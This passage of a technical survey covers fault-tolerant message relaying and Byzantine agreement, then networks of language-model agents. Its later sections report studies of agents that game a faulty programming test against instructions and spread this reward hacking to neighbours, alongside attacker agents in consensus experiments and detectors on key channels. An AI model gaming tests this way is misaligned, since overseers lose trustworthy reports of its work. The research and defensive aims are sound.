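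However, this calculation holds only if the attacker cannot react to A's choice of relays. A normally has to tell the relays that it wants their copies, and an attacker that learns this in time can attack exactly those relays or their links. A may then receive only false copies.

Choosing relays at random can also shift the average, because if E and A choose separately, A may accept E's value while E fails to confirm A's. Using the same relays in both directions reduces this risk but does not remove it, because an attacker may alter a relay's messages in only one direction.

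### How little traffic is enough

For a method that must always succeed in one round, the traffic of a Reed–Solomon code is the minimum. Srinathan and colleagues prove this with an argument much like the one that rules out 2f paths. Suppose the parts for two possible values differ on only 2f paths. If E sends one of these values, the attacker can change f of the differing parts to match the other value. If E sends the other value, the attacker can change the remaining f in the same way. A receives identical parts in both cases. Any s − 2f parts must therefore be enough to identify the value, and for a value of L bits they must contain at least L bits between them. This has to hold even for the shortest parts, so the total over all paths is at least

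sL / (s − 2f) bits.

Sending a message from A to E beforehand does not lower this limit, because the attacker may leave that message alone. E then learns only what could have been fixed in advance.

The limit falls if the two sides can exchange more messages. Srinathan, Prasad and Rangan (2007), in *On the optimal communication complexity of multiphase protocols for perfect communication*, prove that reliable delivery needs traffic on the order of sL/(s − f) however many rounds it takes, and that three rounds are enough to achieve this. For s = 2f + 1, that is a fixed multiple of L, while a one-round method needs 2f + 1 times L, so the difference is large when values are long and there are many faults.

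This saving again depends on stationary faults. The 2004 paper shows that under a moving attacker, the higher limit of sL/(s − 2f) applies however many rounds the agents use, probably because they can no longer save traffic by finding and avoiding the faulty paths.

Designers can also trade rounds for traffic in smaller steps. *On the Trade-Off between Network Connectivity, Round Complexity, and Communication Complexity of Reliable Message Transmission* (2012) gives the minimum number of rounds for any combination of number of paths, message length and permitted traffic, and a protocol that achieves that minimum when averaged over long messages.

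Digests can beat these limits because the proofs assume an attacker with unlimited computing power and demand delivery without any chance of error.

Keeping the value secret from the relays takes more traffic. For s = 2f + 1 paths, Spini and Zémor (2016), in *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission in Two Rounds*, report that an early three-round protocol needed traffic on the order of s⁵ times the length of the secret, and that a later two-round protocol reduced this to s³. Their own two-round protocol needs about 5s times the length, down from an earlier record of about 6s. Resch and Yuan (2023), in *Two-Round Perfectly Secure Message Transmission with Optimal Transmission Rate*, reduce this to about 2s for long secrets and prove that 2s is the minimum for two-round protocols under an assumption that all known efficient ones satisfy. Plain copying, which protects the value but not its secrecy,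 needs s times the length, so secrecy now roughly doubles the traffic for long secrets.

A different limit applies if the origin may be faulty and all honest agents have to agree on what it sent. Dolev and Reischuk proved that in any protocol without random choices, honest agents then have to send on the order of f² messages. With fewer messages, some agent would hear from so few others that the attacker could control all of them. *Communication Complexity of Byzantine Agreement, Revisited* (2018) proves that random choices do not remove this requirement if the attacker can see a message, take over its sender and delete the message before it arrives.

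### When every pair exchanges messages at once

In a consensus process, each agent sends the same value to everyone. Other algorithms, such as those for multiplying large matrices or finding shortest routes, need a different message for each pair of agents. Researchers usually study these algorithms in a complete network where each link can carry one short message in each direction per round.

Without attacks, 30 agents can exchange all 870 messages in one round. When a link is attacked, messages have to go through other agents, and each pair has 28 possible relays. If every agent sends a copy of each message through all 28, the link from E to B has to carry E's messages for the 28 other agents, and every other link has the same load. Both rounds of relaying therefore take 28 times as long. Using only 2f + 1 relays per pair reduces the load, but links still carry an average of 2f + 1 messages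 in each round, however evenly the designer spreads the detours.

Parter and Yogev (2018) analyse this problem for general networks in *Low Congestion Cycle Covers and Their Applications*. If each detour has at most d links and no link belongs to more than c detours, all the messages can arrive in roughly d + c rounds. Using the shortest detours can be slow, because nearly all of them may use the same link. Parter and Yogev show how to find detours that are fairly short and well spread across the links, and use them to withstand one altered message per round.

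In a complete network, coded parts remove most of the overload if messages are long. Suppose an attacker controls one link at each of the 30 agents in every round. A may then receive two false parts of a message from E, one altered on a link from E in round one and the other on a link to A in round two. With 28 relays and two false parts, each part contains 1/24 of the message. Every link carries 28 parts per round, or 1.17 messages, so the whole exchange takes little more than two messages per link. But the messages need at least 24 × 5 = 120 bits, and many more in a larger network, so short messages in large networks remain difficult.

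**Correcting only what went wrong**

Fischer and Parter (2023), in *Distributed CONGEST Algorithms against Mobile Adversaries*, save traffic by relaying corrections instead of the messages themselves:

1. All agents send their messages directly. If the attacker controls F links, at most 2F messages arrive altered, one in each direction on each link.
2. The sender of each message enters it in a list with the number +1, and the receiver enters the version it received with −1. For an intact message the two entries cancel. If E sent 20 and A received 35, both entries remain.
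3. Agents compress their lists into short sketches, which they can merge with one another. From a merged sketch, an agent can extract a random entry that did not cancel.
4. The agents merge the sketches along 30 stars, one for each agent. The star around B consists of all of B's links, so any two agents can reach each other within it in at most two hops. Each link belongs to only two stars.
5. One agent collects the results and keeps only the corrections that enough stars have reported. It then encodes these and sends one part over each star.

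The agents repeat steps 2 to 5 a logarithmic number of times. Each repetition removes a fixed share of the remaining errors. As fewer errors remain, each one appears in more of the random samples, so the collecting agent can require more reports before it accepts a correction.

An attacker that changes which links it attacks between rounds could eventually damage every star, so the agents use another code on each star that tolerates a small share of altered messages over the whole exchange. The attacker controls too few links to exceed that share on most stars. In a network of n agents, the method withstands attacks on a number of links proportional to n in each round, but it multiplies the number of rounds by a power of log n.

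This total is small compared with the roughly n²/2 links in the network, and it also matters which links are attacked. Fifteen attacked links that divide the 30 agents into pairs damage all 30 stars, although each agent has only one bad link.

**Limiting the attacks at each agent**

Their 2025 paper deals with this pattern by limiting the fraction of each agent's links that the attacker controls in a round. Fischer and Parter prove four results:

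| Fraction of each agent's links under attack | Can the attacker react to what agents do? | Do agents make random choices? | Rounds for each original round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small constant | No, it chooses all links in advance | Yes | Constant |
| exp(−√(log n · log log n)) | Yes | Yes | Constant |
| A small constant | Yes | No | Proportional to log n |
| Proportional to 1/√n | Yes | No | Constant |

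The fraction in the second result shrinks as the network grows, but more slowly than any fixed power of n. The 2025 results only partly replace the 2023 method, because that method can withstand an attacker that controls a large part of one agent's links.

All four results use a two-round coded relay. To send A a long bundle, E encodes it and sends one bit to each agent, and each agent passes its bit on to A. An attacker that controls a fraction α of each agent's links can alter at most αn bits as they leave E and αn as they reach A, and a suitable code can correct these errors. Every agent can receive a bundle from a different sender at the same time without overloading any link.

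The problem is that A needs short messages from everyone, not one long bundle from E. In the third result, the agents solve this by repeatedly exchanging bundles with a single partner. With four agents, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11, it works like this:

- Agents 00 and 10 exchange bundles, so that 00 holds everything the two had for 00 and 01, and 10 holds everything for 10 and 11. Agents 01 and 11 do the same.
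- Agents 00 and 01 then exchange bundles, so that each holds only the messages addressed to itself. Agents 10 and 11 do the same.

Each agent now has the messages from all four. For 32 agents this takes five exchanges, one for each digit of their labels, which explains the factor of log n.

The fourth result needs only two stages because each agent handles many smaller bundles at once. With 900 agents in 30 groups of 30, one agent in each group collects the group's messages for group 1, another collects those for group 2, and so on. These agents then deliver the messages to the receivers. Because the code spreads each bundle over fewer agents, on the order of √n, the method tolerates only a correspondingly small number of attacker-controlled links at each agent.

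In the first result, the agents encode each message for A and divide it into several parts. For each part, they pick an agent at random, and everyone sends that part of their messages to it to be forwarded to A as a bundle. An attacker that had to choose its links before these random choices will hit only a small share of the parts. The method does not work against an attacker that can see each choice, because it will attack the links to the chosen agent.

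For the second result, the agents again exchange messages directly and correct only the errors. They form random groups of senders and store a sketch of each group's messages across the network. The storage code lets a receiver recover any bit of a sketch by reading only a few places. In each group, only a few senders' messages reach A altered, so short sketches are enough for A to find and correct them.

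These results describe how the number of tolerable attacks grows as networks become very large, and the proven constants are tiny. The theorem behind the coded relay requires α to be at most 1/80,000, which allows less than one attacked link per agent in a network with fewer than 80,000 agents. This limit could probably be much larger, but as proven it guarantees nothing for a network of 30 agents. A designer of such a network would do better to combine messages until they are long enough to divide among the 28 relays.

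## What agreement among relays does not prove

If E's thermometer is broken and reads 35 when the temperature is 20, three honest relays deliver three copies of 35. A correctly concludes that E sent 35 but gets the temperature wrong. Comparing copies protects a value only between the origin and the receiver, and only if the relays are separate agents that do not all fail together.

### An origin that tells everyone the same lie

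More relays cannot help A here, because each repeats E's number correctly. Lamport and colleagues discuss the same problem in a missile defence system with several computers. The computers can agree on a radar reading, but if the radar is faulty, that reading is meaningless. Important readings therefore need several instruments as well as several computers.

Separate instruments rarely give exactly the same number, so A can take the median instead of looking for identical readings. If three thermometers side by side measure 19.8, 20.1 and 35, the median is 20.1. With 2f + 1 instruments, of which at most f are faulty, the median lies within the range of the readings from the working instruments. A still needs to receive each reading intact, so three thermometers with three relays each would require nine copies.

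### An origin that tells its neighbours different things

An origin that gives its neighbours different numbers is easier to handle, because the neighbours can compare what they received. Suppose the origin E and its neighbours A, B and C are all linked to one another, and at most one of the four is faulty. In the 1982 algorithm by Lamport and colleagues, each neighbour sends the number it got from E to the other two. It then takes the majority of the three numbers it has, or the median if there is no majority.

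If E is faulty and sends 20 to A and B but 35 to C, the result is:

| Receiver | Directly from E | Relayed by the other two | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 from B, 35 from C | 20 |
| B | 20 | 20 from A, 35 from C | 20 |
| C | 35 | 20 from A, 20 from B | 20 |

All three receivers settle on 20. If E sends three different numbers, such as 20, 35 and 50, each receiver has the same three numbers after relaying and takes the median, 35. E can still choose a false number, but it cannot make honest agents accept different ones.

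A cannot tell whether E is faulty or C lied about receiving 35, because A would receive the same messages in both cases. It does not need to, since 20 is the right choice either way. C can tell that E is faulty, because otherwise both A and B would have to be lying.

Three agents are too few to guarantee that the honest ones agree when one may be faulty. Suppose only E, A and B exist. As in Dolev's three-agent example, if A receives 20 from E and hears from B that E sent 35, A cannot tell whether E or B is faulty. A has to accept 20 in case E is honest. But if E did send 35 to B, B has to accept 35 by the same reasoning, and the two honest agents disagree.

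The one-third limit, n > 3f with the origin included, extends this to larger groups. For example, six agents cannot handle two faults. If they could, three computers that each ran two of the agents could handle one faulty computer, which is impossible, because one faulty computer amounts to two faulty agents. Seven agents can handle two faults, but they need three rounds of messages, with 120 messages in the last round.

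Accepting roughly equal values does not lower the requirement. Suppose three agents could always end up with values within 10 of each other, and within 10 of an honest origin's number. E could then send 0 for "no" and 60 for "yes". A receiver with a value of 10 or less would decide "no", and one with 50 or more would decide "yes". A receiver with a value in between would copy the other receiver's decision, or choose "no" if the other was also undecided. The three agents would then agree exactly on a yes-or-no question, which the argument above rules out.

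Signatures help because A and B can show each other the two conflicting numbers that E signed. Both then know that E is faulty and can fall back on the same default value. A shared cable doesn't ensure that all receivers read the same value. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty device can send a signal so weak that some receivers on the same wire read it as 0 and others as 1.

### Relays that fail together

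Seven relays that each fail 10 per cent of the time prevent A from getting the true reading only 0.27 per cent of the time, but only if they fail independently. Suppose they all run the same software, and a flaw in it corrupts all seven copies 1 per cent of the time. The total risk is then

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0027 = 0.0127, or about 1.3 per cent.

| Relays | Risk if failures are independent | Risk with a shared flaw 1% of the time |
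|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 1.8% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 1.3% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 1.1% |
| 21 | 0.0001% | 1.0% |

Adding more relays never brings the risk below 1 per cent. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) proves this in general for groups of agents that vote. If a common cause makes enough agents endorse the same false result to win the vote, the chance of accepting a false result is at least the chance of that cause. Adding more agents of the same kind does not lower this minimum.

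A can also accept a false message when its relays share a flaw, because the false copies may match. If a software update makes every relay convert temperatures to Fahrenheit, A receives seven identical copies of 68.

The counting rule still works if the designer counts causes of failure instead of relays. If no manufacturer supplied more than three of the seven relays, a flaw in one manufacturer's devices can affect at most three, and the other four will outvote them, provided nothing else fails at the same time.

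Separate development does not guarantee independence. He and Yu cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program failed together. Testing relays in pairs may not reveal the danger either. Suppose three relays are each wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, as they would be if they were independent. Two very different patterns fit these figures:

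- In one, the four equally likely outcomes are that no relay is wrong or that one of the three possible pairs is wrong. The majority is then wrong three times in four.
- In the other, either exactly one relay is wrong, in one of three ways, or all three are. The majority is then wrong only one time in four.

The designer therefore has to measure how often a majority of relays fail together. Such failures are rare, so this takes many tests. If 300 tests produce no joint failure, the designer can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, the designer needs about three million tests with no joint failure.

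### One attacker with several identities

The comparison also fails if one device can pose as several neighbours (a Sybil attack). Fixed cables prevent this, but radio links between robots do not.

Mallmann-Trenn, Cavorsi and Gil (2020), in *Crowd Vetting*, use physical evidence from the radio signal, such as its direction, as Akgün and colleagues later did. For each message, a robot calculates a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that the sender is a separate device. The robots combine these scores in two stages:

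1. Each robot adds up a neighbour's scores over several rounds. It provisionally trusts the neighbour if the average is at least one half.
2. The robots exchange their lists of trusted neighbours. To decide about neighbour j, robot i takes a majority vote among the robots that it provisionally trusts and that are also neighbours of j.

Common neighbours therefore serve as witnesses to whether an agent exists, much as they serve elsewhere as witnesses to what it sent. In simulations where all robots could hear one another, there were ten detectable false identities or impostors for every honest robot. For every two honest robots there was also one "hidden" attacker, which used only its own name but gave false opinions about others. The table shows how many rounds the robots needed for at least an even chance of identifying every impostor:

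| Honest robots | Rounds using only their own observations | Rounds using neighbours' opinions too |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 10 |
| 100 | 32 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 43 | 6 |

A robot working alone needs more rounds in a larger group because it has more chances to make a mistake. When robots share opinions, a larger group also gives each robot more witnesses, and their number grows fast enough to more than offset the extra chances of a mistake.

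The physical evidence is essential because, as Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues note, if false identities outnumber a robot's honest neighbours, the robot cannot tell the two groups apart from their messages alone. For each pair of linked robots, the honest witnesses must also outnumber the hidden attackers. The proofs assume that the scores are independent. A metal wall that distorted the signal for many robots at once would violate this assumption, and the witnesses could then all be wrong together. The method cannot show whether a real robot is telling the truth, so hidden attackers remain trusted.

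### When relays paraphrase

All of these problems arise in networks of language-model agents, which are programs that use a large language model to read messages and decide what to write or do next. These agents also create a new problem because they often paraphrase messages. If E reports that a server needs restarting, B may write "restart the server" and C may write "the server requires a reboot". Both B and C are honest, but their copies do not match. A receiver that counts identical copies treats each paraphrase as a different value, so it may accept nothing.

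The simplest solution is for ordinary software to forward the original text unchanged, while the language model adds any comments separately. A can then count copies as usual, or compare digests if the text is long. Digests work only for verbatim text, since even one extra space changes them.

If agents write their own versions, the designer can convert these to a standard form before comparing them. He and Yu describe two models that each write a rule allowing access to the same online storage. The rules have the same effect, but their parts are in a different order, so their digests differ. A program can sort the parts into a fixed order before computing the digests. However, two agents may write the same rule but interpret it differently, so that their texts match although they have approved different things. For example, one may take a wildcard to include every subfolder, while the other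 takes it to include only the top folder.

A more basic difference is that language-model agents often work out an answer themselves instead of passing on someone else's. Their agreement is then meant to be evidence that the answer is true, which agreement among relays was never meant to be. Whether it is good evidence depends on how independently the agents reached the answer.

### Experiments with faulty language-model agents

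In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tested whether such agents can agree at all. They told 15 honest agents to settle on the same whole number between 0 and 50, while a growing number of attackers tried to prevent this. All the agents used Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from 2024, and could see everyone's latest proposal.

With 15 honest agents, the condition n > 3f allows up to seven attackers. In an experiment with ten runs per setting, the honest agents agreed in seven runs with no attackers, one run with two attackers and three runs with four. These failures are consistent with the theory, which guarantees only that a suitable algorithm exists. The agents had instructions to move towards the bulk of the proposals, but no exact rule for doing so.

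Anand and Pappas then added a filter that removed the highest and lowest proposals before the agents saw them. The agents agreed in all ten runs, with two attackers and with four. The filter also worked when it removed more values than necessary. It worked with more attackers than the theory allows, probably because the attackers always pushed towards 0 or 50. An attacker that proposed numbers within the honest range could get past the filter. In an incomplete network where the honest agents already agreed most of the time, the filter made little difference.

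The experiment counts any common number as a success, so it tests agreement and not truth. Two other experiments use questions with known answers.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes weighting each answer by the agent's confidence in it. Agents adopt a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. The paper tests this method, CP-WBFT, on seven agents in six network layouts. With six of the seven faulty and every agent linked to every other, the group answered 90 per cent of the maths questions correctly when agents stated their own confidence, and all of them when a separate program estimated it from the model's internal activity. On questions about whether a request was safe to answer, the group scored 30 per cent with stated confidence and 100 per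 cent with estimated confidence.

Six faulty agents out of seven is far beyond the classical limit of one third, but these were weaker models that gave wrong answers without trying to exploit the confidence scores, which is far from the worst case. Each test also had only ten questions, chosen because strong models tended to answer them correctly and weak ones did not.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, repeated the test with attackers that sent wrong answers and claimed complete confidence. They compared CP-WBFT with their own method, in which each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself. It discards up to F of those that score lower than its own answer, then uses the rest to revise its answer. The table shows how often the majority of the honest agents were right after six rounds, with ranges covering different network layouts:

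| Maths test | Honest agents | Attackers | Senders state confidence | Receivers score answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 4 strong, 2 weak | 1 | 47–50% | 73–75% |
| AIME 2025 | 4 strong, 2 weak | 1 | 0% | 77–83% |
| HMMT 2025 | 4 using GPT-5.6-sol | 3 | 10% | 93% |

An attacker that can choose its own weight in the vote defeats the first method. The second does much better, even with three attackers among seven agents. The one-third limit does not rule this out, because it applies to agents that know only what others tell them, whereas an agent that can check a solution has its own evidence.

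In the last row, all four honest agents had every answer right before they exchanged messages, so communication could only make them worse, and it did, even with the better method. Weaker models had more to gain, and improved from about 43 per cent to between 55 and 60 on MATH-500. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent may reject correct answers, and that they tested only one kind of attack in networks of seven or nine agents. Seven agents also need 91 language model calls per question.

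### Different models with the same mistakes

Honest agents can also be wrong together. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on two large sets of multiple-choice answers. For each pair of models, they looked at the questions that both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong option:

| Data | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
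|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. This was also true of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

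These figures do not measure how often one model would catch another's mistakes. Suppose two models each get 100 questions wrong, but only ten of those questions are the same, and both models give the same wrong answer to all ten. By Kim and colleagues' measure, they agree on 100 per cent of the questions both get wrong, yet comparing their answers would reveal 90 of each model's 100 mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore counts shared wrong answers as a proportion of all cases in which at least one model is wrong, and corrects for chance. In this example, the proportion before correction is 10 out of 190, or about 5 per cent.

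Voting can fail to help when models share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one. If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right 99.6 per cent of the time. Weak models may explain part of the poor result, since every model had an equal vote.

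He and Yu call the general danger the Honest Quorum Problem. In their example, several language-model agents review a request to give a software account permission to change a live system. They all authenticate correctly, reply on time, sign their votes and tell everyone the same thing. Yet they approve the request, although it breaks the rule that keeps the account separate from the live system. None of them is faulty in the usual sense, so a limit on the number of Byzantine agents does not rule out this failure.

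They add two numbers to the usual limit f. Besides the f Byzantine agents, up to e honest ones may approve the same bad request, and up to u honest ones may fail to approve a good one. With N agents, the number of approvals required, q, must satisfy three conditions:

- q > f + e, so that a bad request cannot pass,
- q > (N + f)/2, so that two conflicting requests cannot both pass,
- q ≤ N − f − u, so that a good request can pass.

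The first and third follow the same reasoning as the threshold for relayed copies. He and Yu give an invented example with seven agents, one of them Byzantine. If the agents are copies of one model, with e = 5 and u = 2, no threshold works, because a safe vote needs all seven approvals and only four are certain to be available. If the agents use three different models, with e = 2 and u = 1, a threshold of exactly 5 works. The example shows why shared errors matter, but it provides no evidence that mixing models would reduce them by this much.

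He and Yu also prove that no rule based only on votes and signatures can guarantee a correct decision. The same votes could occur whether the request is good or bad, so the rule must give the same result in both cases. The proof that 2f relays are not enough uses much the same argument.

### Cheating that spreads between neighbours

The limits described so far assume a fixed number of faulty agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that this number can grow among language-model agents, because they imitate what they see. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The study covers 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models.

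The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong and rejected correct code. An agent could pass this test only by cheating with code written specifically to pass that test, which the instructions forbade. Among agents using the model gpt-5.6-luna, 7 per cent cheated when they worked alone, compared with 94 per cent after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

For the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated every time, while 64 other planted agents always submitted honest code. The records did not mark any submission as accepted. When the planted honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the round after the planted agent first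 cheated to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

The last comparison alone does not prove that neighbours were the cause, because agents in these networks acquired cheating neighbours as the behaviour spread, not by random assignment. The smaller experiments provide stronger evidence because Vaid controlled what each agent saw in them.

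A designer who set f to one, expecting at most one faulty agent, would have had about 57 by the end, out of the 191 that were free to choose. Agreement among the agents would also be weak evidence, because six neighbours that use the same trick may all have picked it up, directly or indirectly, from one source. Dolev's route lists would expose a common source if the agents had forwarded a message, but these agents wrote their own versions. Comparing the texts would not have revealed the source in the first experiment either, because every cheating agent wrote original code.

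Agents also cheated without a planted cheater. When the instructions included a sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. With an empty record and without that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. A sentence that every agent reads can therefore act as a shared flaw.

Cheats could still do harm after being rejected. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. A value discarded by a numerical filter has no further effect, but a language model that reads rejected work has still learned how to cheat. Withholding such work is probably safer than labelling it.

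Warnings from honest agents helped more. In one test, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In the large networks, warnings kept cheating at 12 per cent instead of 30. Warnings were much less effective once the record showed the cheat as accepted. In that case, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning.

The effect did not always carry over to new work. When agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, every agent followed the rule on the second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

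### Mixing models, using tools and guarding key channels

Models differed greatly in Vaid's study. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This suggests that mixing models could slow the spread of cheats, although a model that resists one kind of error may not resist another. Vaid notes that an earlier study of different versions found the opposite ranking, and Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. He and Yu therefore consider diversity useful only if tests on the actual task show that it reduces shared errors. They recommend repeating the tests about every 30 days and whenever a model, its tools or its sources change, because an update can introduce a new shared flaw.

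Using different models does not help if they all read the same false document. Agents can avoid this problem by checking answers against something outside the group, such as a calculator, a database or a program that tests the proposed change. He and Yu's impossibility proof does not apply to a group with a reliable outside check. But the automated test in Vaid's experiments was faulty. Adding a note that the test was faulty roughly halved copying in two of three models, but 81 per cent of agents using the third still cheated. A language model used as the judge can also be unreliable. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrate models less accurate than themselves because they mark shared mistakes as correct.

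Checking every message takes a lot of time and resources, so *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) looks for the channels where a false message would do the most harm, counting each direction as a separate channel. It ranks channels partly by their position in the network, giving a higher score to those that carry much of the traffic or have no short alternative route. It also measures how much removing a channel or blanking out its messages lowers the system's accuracy when there are no attacks. On average, 20 per cent of the channels accounted for more than half of the successful attacks.

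In a simulated customer service system, the top-ranked tenth of channels covered 33.9 per cent of successful attacks, compared with 15.5 per cent for channels chosen at random. Placing detectors on one fifth of the channels, chosen by rank, prevented 32.2 per cent of attacks, compared with 14 per cent for random placement, so about two thirds of attacks still succeeded. With these detectors and no attack, the system completed 93.3 per cent of its tasks correctly.
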